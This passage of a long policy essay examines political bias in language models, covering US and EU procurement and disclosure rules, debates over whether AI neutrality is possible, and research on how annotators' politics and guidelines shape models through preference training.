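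The ban also covers only what developers do intentionally. If the company gives its annotators a neutral guideline but most of them favour a higher minimum wage, the model may end up with the same lean without anyone intending it. A developer that never measures its annotators' politics is therefore safer under the ban than one that measures them, finds a lean and trains on the data anyway. Requiring developers to report who the annotators were would remove that advantage.

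### From the memo to contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has written its own AI contract clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the version GSA issued in autumn 2026, after receiving more than 75 comments on an earlier draft. The clause took effect on 19 October, though contracting officers could use it sooner, and it remains in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule.

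The new clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the draft's ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. A contractor must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. Since this duty covers training, a careless annotation process could in principle breach it. But without the ban on embedded judgments, the order's disclosure exception has nothing to apply to, so a contractor gains little under this clause by publishing its guidelines.

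The clause relies more on testing than on documents. The government may run its own automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and it may suspend a model at any time. A contractor has seven calendar days to report a change that materially increases bias in the model's output.

The reporting duty is promising because developers update their models often, and a new round of preference training could change a model's slant after the agency has tested it. But it is hard to decide when an increase in slant is material. If a model's score on Anthropic's paired-prompt test fell from 98% to 94%, the model would have treated the two sides unequally on 54 more of the 1,350 pairs. One contractor might report that drop, while another might attribute it to a change in the test. The duty would work better if the contract named a test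 and the size of the drop that triggers a report.

The Pentagon has stayed closer to the order. On 20 October 2026, its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, issued guidance with three templates, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Officials use one to choose which information a purchase requires, another to ask vendors for it, and the third to write the principles into the contract. Tenaglia describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory but allows each part of the department to adapt the wording. An official who cared about preference data could therefore add it to the request. A vendor that sells one model to the Pentagon and a civilian agency may now have to meet two different standards derived from the same order.

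### Pressure on lawful speech

The most serious objection to the federal approach is that it lets officials influence what private companies' models say. In the United States, a company may lawfully sell a chatbot that argues for raising the minimum wage or for abolishing it. Few companies will want to train a separate model for the government, so a condition a developer accepts to win a federal contract could change the answers everyone gets. Developers might also avoid positions they think officials dislike, even if no contract requires them to.

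The order's full wording, which Harper quotes, adds to this worry because it gives "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) as an example of an ideological dogma. Vought left the example out when restating the principle, but a vendor who has read the order knows which answers the administration had in mind. A later administration could also apply the same words to different views.

Supporters can reply that the government may choose what it buys. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer questions about benefits has a good reason to want one that doesn't promote political views. American courts generally give the government more freedom to set conditions on what it pays for than to control what the recipient does elsewhere. In 2013, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups taking federal money to fight AIDS had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule went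 beyond the programme the money was for. A vendor could also meet the government's conditions with a separate system prompt and leave its public product unchanged. M-26-04 allows for this by listing customisable system instructions among the features an agency can ask about.

That answers part of the objection. xAI's changes to Grok showed that a system prompt can change a model's answers considerably, but some of Grok's leanings remained. If a slant comes from preference training, the vendor may have to retrain the model, and its other customers would then get the new version too.

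The objection is much weaker against a rule that only requires disclosure. The European template applies equally to a developer that trains its model to favour unions and one that trains it to favour employers, and no official has to decide which is biased. The America First Policy Institute's proposal for compulsory specifications would likewise leave the choice of values to companies. Compelling a company to publish facts still burdens its speech to some degree, but the company can still build the model it wants. By contrast, the GSA's clause lets the government decide what counts as bias and suspend a model on that basis. An agency could reduce the danger by publishing its test questions and results, so outsiders could see whether it was punishing unequal treatment or just unwelcome opinions.

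### Vague terms

Critics also object that nobody can comply with terms as vague as "ideological dogmas". A model that reports the research on minimum wages accurately may look neutral to one official and partisan to another. Several companies and other commenters objected to the phrase "unbiased AI principles" in the GSA's draft, and the agency mostly removed it. But the phrase "reasonable efforts" is hardly more precise. It mainly makes the duty easier to meet, because a contractor can comply even if the model turns out to be slanted.

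Vought's memo handles the problem better in one respect, because it turns an abstract principle into a list of documents. A vendor knows whether it has handed over its system prompt and bias test results, even if it does not know whether its model is neutral. Adding the annotation guidelines and agreement rates on political topics to that list would not make the vendor's task any vaguer.

Even with precise wording, whoever receives the documents has to send back inadequate ones. The European template defines exactly which share of crawled websites a company must list, yet companies responded with general descriptions such as "document sharing sites". A federal agency is well placed to reject such responses because it can withhold payment, while the AI Office has dozens of companies to supervise and many other duties.

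### Vendors that test themselves

The enhanced list in M-26-04 covers bias tests that the vendor ran itself, so a vendor could choose the test on which its model does best. Requiring the method along with the results lets an agency see whether a test covered only a few topics or used the vendor's own model as the grader. But agencies need people who can recognise these problems.

The GSA's clause lets the government run its own tests, which deals with the conflict of interest but doesn't settle who writes the questions. An agency could start by testing every model it was considering with Anthropic's public prompt pairs, in the configuration it planned to buy, using a grader that none of the vendors had made. If it found a political lean, it would still need information about post-training to judge whether the vendor's proposed fix was likely to work.

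### Resellers without the answers

Federal agencies often buy AI through a reseller or as part of a larger software product, and the seller may know little about how the developer trained the model. Vought acknowledges that what an agency can find out depends on the developer's willingness to help, and tells agencies to take this into account. A strict requirement could therefore exclude honest resellers that cannot get the information, while a loose one would let a developer avoid questions by selling through someone else.

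Europe has a similar gap. If a company fine-tunes another company's model and becomes responsible for the result, its summary only has to cover the data it added. Bielik, a Polish model based on one from Mistral, has such a summary. To learn about the preferences in the original model, a reader would need a summary from Mistral, which may not exist until 2027 for models released before August 2025.

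The GSA's clause now applies even less directly to developers. It binds subcontractors only if they handle government data, and it requires the main contractor to use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's head of external affairs, had argued for such a change, and Will quotes him as saying, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That rule is reasonable for protecting government data, because a company that never handles the data cannot leak it, but it is poor for addressing political slant, because the developer wrote the guidelines and chose the annotators whether or not it handles that data. Agencies could address this by accepting a confidential disclosure directly from the developer, which every reseller of the model could then rely on.

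## The view that no model can be neutral

President Trump's order calls for neutral models, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish tests of how objective or even-handed their models are. Some researchers think no model can be neutral, because a developer cannot avoid favouring some political views over others. If they are right, a developer should disclose which way its model leans instead of claiming that it is neutral.

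*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) takes some of its reasons from political philosophy. A view halfway between left and right is still a political view. A model that proposes a small rise in the minimum wage favours moderates over people who want a large rise and people who want none. Refusing to answer isn't neutral either, because inaction tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even giving every side a polite hearing puts tolerance and civility ahead of other values. It is also impossible to check fully for neutrality, since the effects of an answer are uncertain and the developer's intentions are hidden.

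Their other reasons are technical. People write the training data and judge the answers, and their biases can carry over to the model. A model's answers also vary by chance, so one that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer. These points show that neutrality is hard to achieve, but the argument about the midpoint implies something stronger, that developers have no neutral position to aim for.

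*Clash of Languages* (2026) gives the midpoint argument some experimental support. The researchers tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, and measured where each model's neutral point fell between two poles from the same model in the same language. On AI regulation, the neutral point varied about three times as much between languages as between models. The shifts also depended on the topic, so no language had a fixed lean that a developer could correct.

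### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues still want developers to try to approximate neutrality. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it. The examples below apply these methods to the minimum wage.

| Level | Approximation | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to discuss it | Users get no information |
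| One answer | Avoidance | The model states the current rate and stops | This can look like an endorsement of that rate |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | The model recommends a rise and labels the answer as left-leaning | The answer may still sway people |
| One model | Uniform neutrality | Users in Texas and California get the same answer | The model can't tailor its answers |
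| One model | Reflective neutrality | The model agrees with each user | Users hear their own views back |
| One model | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings and their likely sources | The leanings remain |
| All models | Neutrality through diversity | Different models recommend different policies | Users have to know which model leans which way |

Some kinds of neutrality conflict with each other. A model that agrees with every user has reflective neutrality but not uniform neutrality, so a developer that calls its model neutral should explain which kind it means.

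Developers also have to decide which questions need balance. Fisher and colleagues wrote questions from 48 statements based on the UN's declaration of human rights, and decided that the right response was a direct answer. They acknowledge that this choice was subjective. GPT-4o gave a direct answer 65% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints 69% of the time. Both models are now old, but the result shows that one developer can see a response as balanced while another sees it as a failure to defend human rights.

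### Whether a left-leaning slant is inevitable

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, makes a separate argument. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and Hagendorff argues that the last two goals must push a model to the left:

- Harmlessness in practice means avoiding hate speech, exclusion and discrimination, which are progressive priorities.
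- Honesty means following the best evidence, and people on the far right are more likely to reject it on subjects such as climate change and vaccines.
- Nothing pushes the other way, because developers don't tell models to honour loyalty, authority or tradition.

Hagendorff concludes that researchers who treat the slant as a defect are in effect arguing against safety training. He also assumes that the slant comes mainly from post-training. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) and other work discussed in a later section cast doubt on that assumption.

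Conservatives care about harm too, which weakens the premise about harmlessness. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) asked American volunteers to rate how relevant various concerns were to their moral decisions, on a six-point scale. Liberals gave harm an average of 4.00 and conservatives 3.43, but conservatives rated it above fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. On a second set of questions, about agreement with moral statements, conservatives scored highest on authority. Participants who guessed how typical liberals and conservatives would rate harm imagined a gap of 1.31 points, more than twice the real one.

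Moral judgments also depend on who is being harmed. Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, rewrote a moral questionnaire so that its items concerned liberals, conservatives or middle-class people. Liberals valued care slightly more than conservatives did, whichever group the items named. They also valued fairness more when the items were about liberals, but not when they were about conservatives. Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026), in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, report twelve studies suggesting that both sides base their morality on harm but disagree about who is vulnerable. Liberals tend to see some groups as especially vulnerable, while conservatives see vulnerability as more individual and evenly spread.

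Training a model to be harmless doesn't determine its politics. An annotator told to reject harmful answers about the minimum wage could reject one that leaves out underpaid cleaners, or one that leaves out teenagers who might lose their jobs. The people who write the annotation guidelines make this political choice when they pick examples of harm, which is a good reason to publish those examples.

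The premise about honesty has better support. Users of the social network X can propose corrections, called Community Notes, to misleading posts. A note counts as helpful only if users who normally disagree with each other both rate it helpful. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) found that 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats received helpful notes, although Democrats posted more. An accuracy rule that both sides help to apply can therefore affect one party much more than the other. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* also reports that politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate news sources much as professional fact-checkers do.

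This doesn't make the slant inevitable, though. The imbalance may depend on which falsehoods are circulating. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* cites a finding that over 90% of articles from fake news sites before the 2016 US election were pro-Trump, and another country or decade might have a different mix. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues found in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) that training reward models on factual data tends to make them lean left. But a model can correct a false claim about vaccines without supporting vaccine mandates.

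Four months after Hagendorff's paper, Anthropic disclosed that it rewards Claude for respecting traditional values and institutions, so it is also no longer safe to claim that nothing pushes the other way.

### Balance and accuracy

Hagendorff is right that balance and accuracy can conflict. The settled answer to "Is human activity causing climate change?" is yes, though some people on one side reject it. The answer to "Should companies pay a carbon tax?" depends on values, because people who accept the science can still disagree about how much to pay now to protect future generations. Different definitions of neutrality lead to different answers to questions like these.

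| Definition | Is human activity causing climate change? | Should companies pay a carbon tax? |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint between the sides | "Perhaps partly" | "Yes, a small one" |
| Refusal | Declines | Declines |
| Reasonable pluralism | "Yes", if the developer considers denial unreasonable; otherwise both views | The main arguments on each side |
| Equal treatment | Equally good essays for "yes" and "no", if users request them | Equally good essays for and against |
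| Equal approval from both sides | Whichever answer both sides approve of most and about equally | Probably one paragraph for each side |
| Standards that depend on the type of question | "Yes" | Both sides, without steering the user |
| Declared standpoint | "Yes" | "Yes", with a note that the model leans left |

Aiming for the midpoint gives a wrong answer to the climate question, and refusing to answer withholds a fact. Sorting questions by type first works better. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, developed at Forum AI, a company that sells evaluations of AI models. Jillian Fisher, the lead author of the impossibility paper, is a co-author. Experts wrote separate rules for factual questions, "should" questions, loaded questions, open-ended questions and requests to argue one side. A model fails if it treats weak evidence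 as equal to strong evidence or refuses to argue a side when asked.

Two experts separately applied these rules to about 160 answers, and their agreement score was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed less about which way the slanted answers leaned, with a score of 0.65, just below the company's minimum of 0.67. People can evidently apply a shared standard fairly consistently, but Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel might have reached different verdicts.

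Someone still has to decide which questions are settled. Fisher and colleagues found that their flowchart for choosing a response worked poorly on the question about the cause of climate change. Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is also a factual question, but the answer depends on the size of the increase and on which studies one trusts. A developer that uses different rules for factual and value questions should therefore publish examples of questions it considers settled, including the difficult ones.

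A published definition may also matter less than who applies it. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had language models judge the neutrality of articles from Wikipedia and Grokipedia, its AI-written rival, using a definition based on Wikipedia's policy. When the researchers removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, the verdicts barely changed. They took this as a sign that the results were robust, but the verdicts may have reflected the models' own standard of neutrality in both tests.

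### Replies to the sceptics

Raz's point about degree answers part of the argument. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.1 treated about two-thirds fewer pairs of requests unequally than its predecessor did, which is an improvement even if no model can be perfectly neutral.

Tests like this don't need a midpoint, because the grader compares two essays with each other. A sceptic can still object to the choice of pairs, since a test that covers only raising the minimum wage and leaving it alone won't show how the model treats people who want to abolish it.

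The best evidence against the sceptics comes from asking people on both sides what they think of a model's answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define the neutral answer as the one with "maximum equal approval". They discard any answer if one side approves of another answer more and the other side approves of it at least as much, then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) presents an earlier version of this definition as a way to quantify Wikipedia's "neutral point of view".

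The test involved 7,434 Americans and 1,600 answers on 20 issues, including the minimum wage. The prompts came from real Reddit posts, many of them politically charged. Participants gave their own position on an issue, then rated an answer without knowing which model wrote it. The ratings were averaged into approval scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answers | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
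|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

If each row were a single answer, Grok's would be ruled out despite its small gap, because both sides preferred the balanced one. The balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree, would then win. The result is also evidence against Hagendorff's view, because the model whose default answers leaned furthest towards liberals could produce balanced ones when asked.

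On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Balanced answers lost less than 10% of the approval that one-sided answers got from their own side, although the loss was 26% for conservatives on abortion. When participants rated whether an answer was fair, the loss was 2% or less, so people may think an answer is fair without liking it. But some participants objected to balance itself, including one who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

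However, Stray and colleagues tested only questions about values, and people can approve of an answer that isn't true. On the cause of climate change, a vague answer might win more equal approval than an accurate one. The researchers expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would push models towards the facts, but they haven't tested this. Community Notes is somewhat encouraging, because it requires agreement between opponents and still didn't produce an even split between the parties.

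Their method also requires someone to decide how many sides an issue has. One rule they suggest would guarantee representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population, where k is the number of sides. With two sides, a group would need half the population, and with five it would need a fifth. People who want to abolish the minimum wage might therefore be left out with two sides but included with five.

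### Declaring a standpoint

If the sceptics are right, developers should disclose their models' political leanings. Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" that would show a model's leanings on separate scales, such as economic and social issues. It would also describe possible sources of bias, including the training data and the people who gave feedback, with separate labels for different countries and languages.

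A useful label would have to be specific. "Leans left" is much less informative than "approval of 0.72 from liberals and 0.60 from conservatives on 20 American issues". Even those averages hide differences between issues, because most of the models Stray and colleagues tested leaned conservative on school vouchers and hate speech. A label that covered every language and topic in *Clash of Languages* would need 224 entries per model. A developer could show users a short summary and publish the full table for researchers.

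Fisher and colleagues point to studies in which models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias, so a label does not always prevent that influence. A label could still help a developer comply with the federal order, which bans building partisan judgments into a model unless users can readily see them.

People could also choose between models with different declared leanings, much as they choose between newspapers. Fisher and colleagues say this choice doesn't exist yet because most models lean liberal. According to The Fulcrum, though, the researcher David Rozado built a deliberately right-leaning model to show the bias of supposedly neutral ones. A developer could train left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced versions from the same starting model and publish the guidelines and preference data for each. Researchers could then see how much the differences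 in guidelines and data changed the answers, which they can rarely do with commercial models.

Stray and colleagues would rather have one source that everyone trusts than several that only their own supporters trust. They leave open whether a model could declare a political view and still win trust on both sides, as mediators with ties to one party in a conflict sometimes do. An outside body would need to check any such declaration, because if a developer described a strong lean as slight, users who tried to allow for it would correct too little.

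## Do annotators' politics and instructions reach the model?

Fisher and colleagues propose a label that would disclose who a model's annotators are. This is worth doing only if the annotators' politics affect the finished model, just as publishing their instructions is worth doing only if the instructions affect it. If neither has much effect, a critic who wants to know why a model leans left should ask for other information.

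### One pair of answers, two panels

Suppose annotators compare two answers to "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" Answer A recommends raising it, and answer B recommends leaving it unchanged. Annotators in group L prefer A 80% of the time, and those in group R prefer it 30% of the time. Each comparison goes to one annotator picked at random.

If 70% of the panel comes from group L, the panel prefers A in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula converts a share p into a reward gap of ln(p / (1 − p)), here 0.62. Reinforcement learning then magnifies that gap by an amount that depends on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

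| Share of panel from group L | A wins | Reward gap | Trained model at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 0.62 | Favours A by about 490 to 1 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | Favours A by about 7 to 1 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | Gives each equally often |
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 | Favours B by about 7 to 1 |

The first and last panels' verdicts differ by only 20 percentage points, but the two resulting models would usually give users opposite recommendations. A panel split evenly between the groups still produces a model that leans toward A, because group L prefers A slightly more reliably than group R prefers B.

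These figures assume that the model can give only two answers and starts out giving each half the time, that the reward model learns the panel's average exactly, and that training reaches the exact solution. The averaging step is standard. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same reasoning to a different mixture, the judgments one annotator makes when rested and when under stress. Their idea that stress changes what annotators reward is still a hypothesis. They also note that independent errors tend to cancel out as a developer collects more judgments, while a lean that much of the panel shares does not, and this applies to any panel.

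The effect is weaker in real training. A real model chooses among a vast number of answers, most of which make neither recommendation. The reward model learns from comparisons about recipes and computer code as well as wages, so it may pick up a political pattern only weakly. Developers also tend to stop well before the exact solution, because optimising hard for an imperfect score makes answers worse. They also choose β, and at β = 1 the models would only match their panels. The odds of 490 to 1 are therefore an illustration of how far training could magnify a modest difference between panels, not a forecast.

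### Whether politics affects the labels

The example applies only if people with different politics judge answers differently, and the evidence on this is mixed. In 2022 Sap and colleagues found that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which texts they label as toxic. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk count this among several results showing that labels reflect the labeller as well as the text. But *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which tested whether language models can predict how individuals perceive a text, found no relevant link between annotators' backgrounds and their labels. It cites one earlier study that also found no link and others that found one. Sap and colleagues looked at beliefs as well as identities, and beliefs may matter more than age or education.

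*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant. It asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany about their politics and had each of them rate five chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. Conservatives rated the answers about 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did. Toxicity ratings didn't differ significantly by politics, although men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. All the prompts concerned gender, so prompts about wages or immigration might have divided people differently.

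People with the same politics also disagreed a lot. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. An annotator's politics therefore predicts any single judgment poorly. Small average differences can still add up over tens of thousands of comparisons. They do in the example, even though nearly a third of group R's judgments go against the group's usual choice.

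Outsiders cannot work out the equivalent of L and R for a commercial model. The contractors who answered OpenAI's survey about InstructGPT were more often Filipino or Bangladeshi than American. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Anthropic's annotators as largely white crowd workers. The two pools evidently differed, but neither description includes politics, and nationality and ethnicity are weak substitutes. For example, a contractor in Manila may have firm views on wages but none on the American parties.

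### Models trained on one side's preferences

Two recent experiments trained separate models on preferences from different political groups. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is closest to the example above. Its questions came from OpinionQA, which pairs American survey questions with answers from people of different backgrounds. A language model rewrote each question as a casual message to a chatbot and wrote replies arguing for each answer option.

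In the Democratic training set, the chosen reply argued for the option that Democrats picked most often, and the rejected reply argued for another. The Republican set used Republicans' answers in the same way. Each set contained 28,170 pairs on 939 questions where the parties' most common answers differed. The researchers used direct preference optimisation with β = 0.1 to train four small open models on each set.

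The preferences reached the models. Both the Democratic and the Republican versions moved towards their own group's answers on questions that were not in the training data. Zhao and colleagues did the same for groups defined by gender, education, income and marital status, and looked at new questions on which the groups disagreed. Before training, a model picked a given group's most common answer 29% of the time. Afterwards it picked its own group's answer 41% of the time and another group's 28%, and this gap was widest for politics. Telling an untrained model that the user belonged to a group had much less effect. It picked that group's answer 30% of the time and another group's 28%.

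The Democratic models also gained more than the Republican ones, by about 6 percentage points, and this happened with all four starting models. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because the starting models already leaned left, which would make the Republican versions harder to train, but they didn't test this explanation. If they are right, equal amounts of Democratic and Republican data would not produce a balanced model.

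Actual training also shifted the models less than the exact solution would. Every comparison in the Republican set favoured the Republican answer, so the exact solution would always choose that answer on those questions. On new questions, the trained models were far from always choosing the Republican answer.

The models also differed in a less expected area, their answers about personal disputes. The researchers gave them posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept posts that revealed little about the poster's politics. The Democratic models affirmed the poster more warmly than the Republican models did, by 0.26 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale. Where this gap was largest, the most similar item in the two training sets was the same survey question with opposite answers chosen. A test with only political questions would miss a difference like this.

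This experiment shows that one-sided preference data can change a model's politics, but it doesn't show that commercial data are one-sided enough to do so. The labels came from the most common survey answers, so each set contained no disagreement, whereas the people in the study by Ali and colleagues disagreed with each other. The researchers also discarded every hedged reply, although many developers want their annotators to reward balance on contested questions. They trained each version only once, and all the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

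Ali and colleagues used real people's ratings and found a smaller effect. They trained seven models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters on equal numbers of ratings from liberals and conservatives. The models that learned from liberals scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those that learned from conservatives. The raters' politics had no detectable effect on toxicity.

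Even that gap is open to interpretation. Conservatives had already rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberals had, so training on their ratings may have changed a model less. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the results and matched human experts 85% of the time. But if it judges emotional awareness more as liberals do than as conservatives do, its grading accounts for part of the gap.

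How a developer handles disagreement among annotators seems to matter at least as much as the annotators' politics. In Ali and colleagues' study, training reduced toxicity by 0.242 when they kept every rating, 0.158 when they took the majority view, and 0.039 when they kept only unanimous ratings. The first two results differ by 0.084, compared with a political effect of 0.049, though these two figures measure different qualities. Keeping every rating also leaves more data to train on, which may account for some of its advantage. Still, a developer that published its annotators' politics but not its rule for split votes could be leaving out the more important fact.

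Neither experiment tested whether the trained models would write equally good essays for opposing sides. A panel's politics could plausibly affect a model's opinions more than its even-handedness, or the reverse, and these results don't show which.

### Judgments without a settled opinion behind them

The same person may judge the same answer differently on another day, but the example treats each group's preferences as fixed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many preference judgments don't reflect a genuine preference. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Converse found that people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave nearly unrelated answers. Some people have no opinion and answer to be cooperative, while others form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

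The researchers looked for this in two datasets that use scores from 0 to 100. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, records how a deliberately diverse group of people rated chatbots' answers. PluriHarms records people's ratings of how harmful a prompt is. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms participant scored one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

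One PRISM participant rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A neutral answer about the minimum wage can also seem either balanced or evasive, so an annotator who rejects it may have no political motive.

When someone rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. The researchers then classified 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt and reply were identical. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 25 cases, had formed one on the spot in 14, and had a genuine preference in only one. They chose these cases because the scores conflicted, so the figures don't show what share of all PRISM ratings lack a real preference.

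Purely random judgments would weaken the effect of a panel's politics without reversing it. If a fifth of the judgments in the example were coin tosses, the panel with 70% from group L would choose A 62% of the time instead of 65%. The trained model would favour A by about 130 to 1 instead of 490 to 1. With the other panel, the model would favour B by about 5 to 1 instead of 7 to 1.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A developer that filters out inconsistent annotators as routine quality control could therefore unintentionally end up with a stricter model.

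That filter probably wouldn't remove one party's annotators, because ideology and other personal traits explained little about which annotators were inconsistent. It could still change how a model handles politics. For example, the model might learn a stricter view of harm and refuse more questions about immigration. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train reward models on the filtered data, so the size of any effect is unknown.

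### What developers tell annotators

A guideline can influence annotators whatever their politics, and even one they usually ignore can affect a panel's choices as much as a large change in its membership. In the example, the panel with 30% from group L chooses A 45% of the time. Suppose a new guideline tells annotators to prefer A, and they obey it in 36% of comparisons and otherwise choose as before. The panel would then choose A 65% of the time, as often as a panel with 70% from group L would without the guideline.

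The experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this, because it works equally well as a test of guidelines. Its two political datasets covered the same questions with the preferred side swapped, much as if one guideline had told annotators to favour Democratic answers and another had told them to favour Republican ones. InstructGPT's hedging and the evasiveness of Anthropic's early assistant suggest that ordinary instructions influence models too.

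Few political instructions to annotators have become public, and most of those emerged through the press. Business Insider, for example, obtained documents that xAI gave to the "AI tutors" who train Grok. According to Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, xAI instructed tutors in these documents to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It also wrote that Grok shouldn't "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias" and should avoid claiming both sides of a debate have merit when they do not.

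The last of these is a sensible rule, similar to the one Forum AI's experts wrote against treating weak evidence as equal to strong. But it leaves the tutor to decide which side has no merit, and a tutor who has just read a warning about woke ideology may be quicker to find fault with answers that lean left.

It isn't clear how much these instructions changed Grok. In the New York Times tests from July 2025, more than half of its answers moved right, but about a third moved left, according to FlowingData. Most of the leftward shifts were on social issues, where instructions about woke ideology should have had the most effect. That counts against the idea that xAI could simply dictate Grok's politics through its tutors. But xAI was also changing Grok's system prompt over the same period, so the tests can't separate the tutors' effect from the prompt's.

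9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* recounts a second case, in which Politico compared two versions of Apple's guidelines for about 200 annotators at Transperfect, a contractor in Barcelona. The March 2025 version dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". It added diversity policies, vaccines, elections and several territorial disputes to a list of sensitive topics that already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights. It also gave more guidance on handling questions about President Trump, though Politico found no change in how the model should ultimately behave towards him.

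Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach "completely false", but didn't deny the specific changes. Both accounts could be true. Annotators who see elections on a list of sensitive topics learn to take care, but not which side to favour. Dropping a section on systemic racism might be a political choice or an editorial one, depending on what replaced it, which anyone with both documents could check.

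Transperfect's co-chief executive said that the company had received more than 70 updates to its guidelines over the past year (roughly one every five days) and that none had changed any policy. At that rate, a developer that published its guidelines once a year would leave out nearly all the versions its annotators had used.

The third set of guidelines came from Surge AI, a company that hires contractors to train other companies' models, including Claude. Inc. magazine found the document, which Surge had last updated in July 2024. Under these guidelines, according to Futurism, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay claiming that all gay people want "to push the gay agenda on us", but could answer a request for a good joke about gay people.

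A critic might see the first rule as liberal, while a supporter might see it as a ban on hostile generalisations about any group. Checking how the guidelines treat the same request about evangelical Christians would show which reading is right. Worked examples are most useful to outsiders in matched pairs of this kind. The document also belonged to a vendor, so a law that required developers to publish only the guidelines they write themselves could miss rules that annotators follow every day.

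### When annotators' politics should matter

It isn't always a fault for annotators' politics to reach the model. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can have, and argues that whether it is a fault depends on the role.

- **Extension:** annotators apply the developer's own judgment to cases that its staff have no time to decide.
- **Evidence:** annotators supply information, either about facts or about what a community thinks.
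- **Authority:** annotators make the decision themselves, as representatives of the public.

OpenAI gave InstructGPT's annotators the first role, applying the researchers' own preferences. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they settled hard cases for annotators in a shared chat room. An annotator in that role who rewards a recommendation to raise the minimum wage, when the instructions say not to, has made a mistake, and it makes sense to screen candidates for agreement with staff. Coyne considers demands for a representative panel misplaced here. The researchers' politics matter most, and the guidelines and screening tests are the best record of them.

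For its early assistant, Anthropic let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", and didn't filter them by how often they agreed. Coyne classes this as evidence. It also leaves much more room for the workers' own politics than InstructGPT's approach did. An outsider trying to explain a slant in Anthropic's assistant would therefore learn more from knowing who the workers were than from reading their instructions, while for InstructGPT the instructions would be more informative.

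The table applies the roles to a model that answers questions about the minimum wage. The first three columns follow Coyne, with adapted examples, and the last column adds what each role implies for disclosure.

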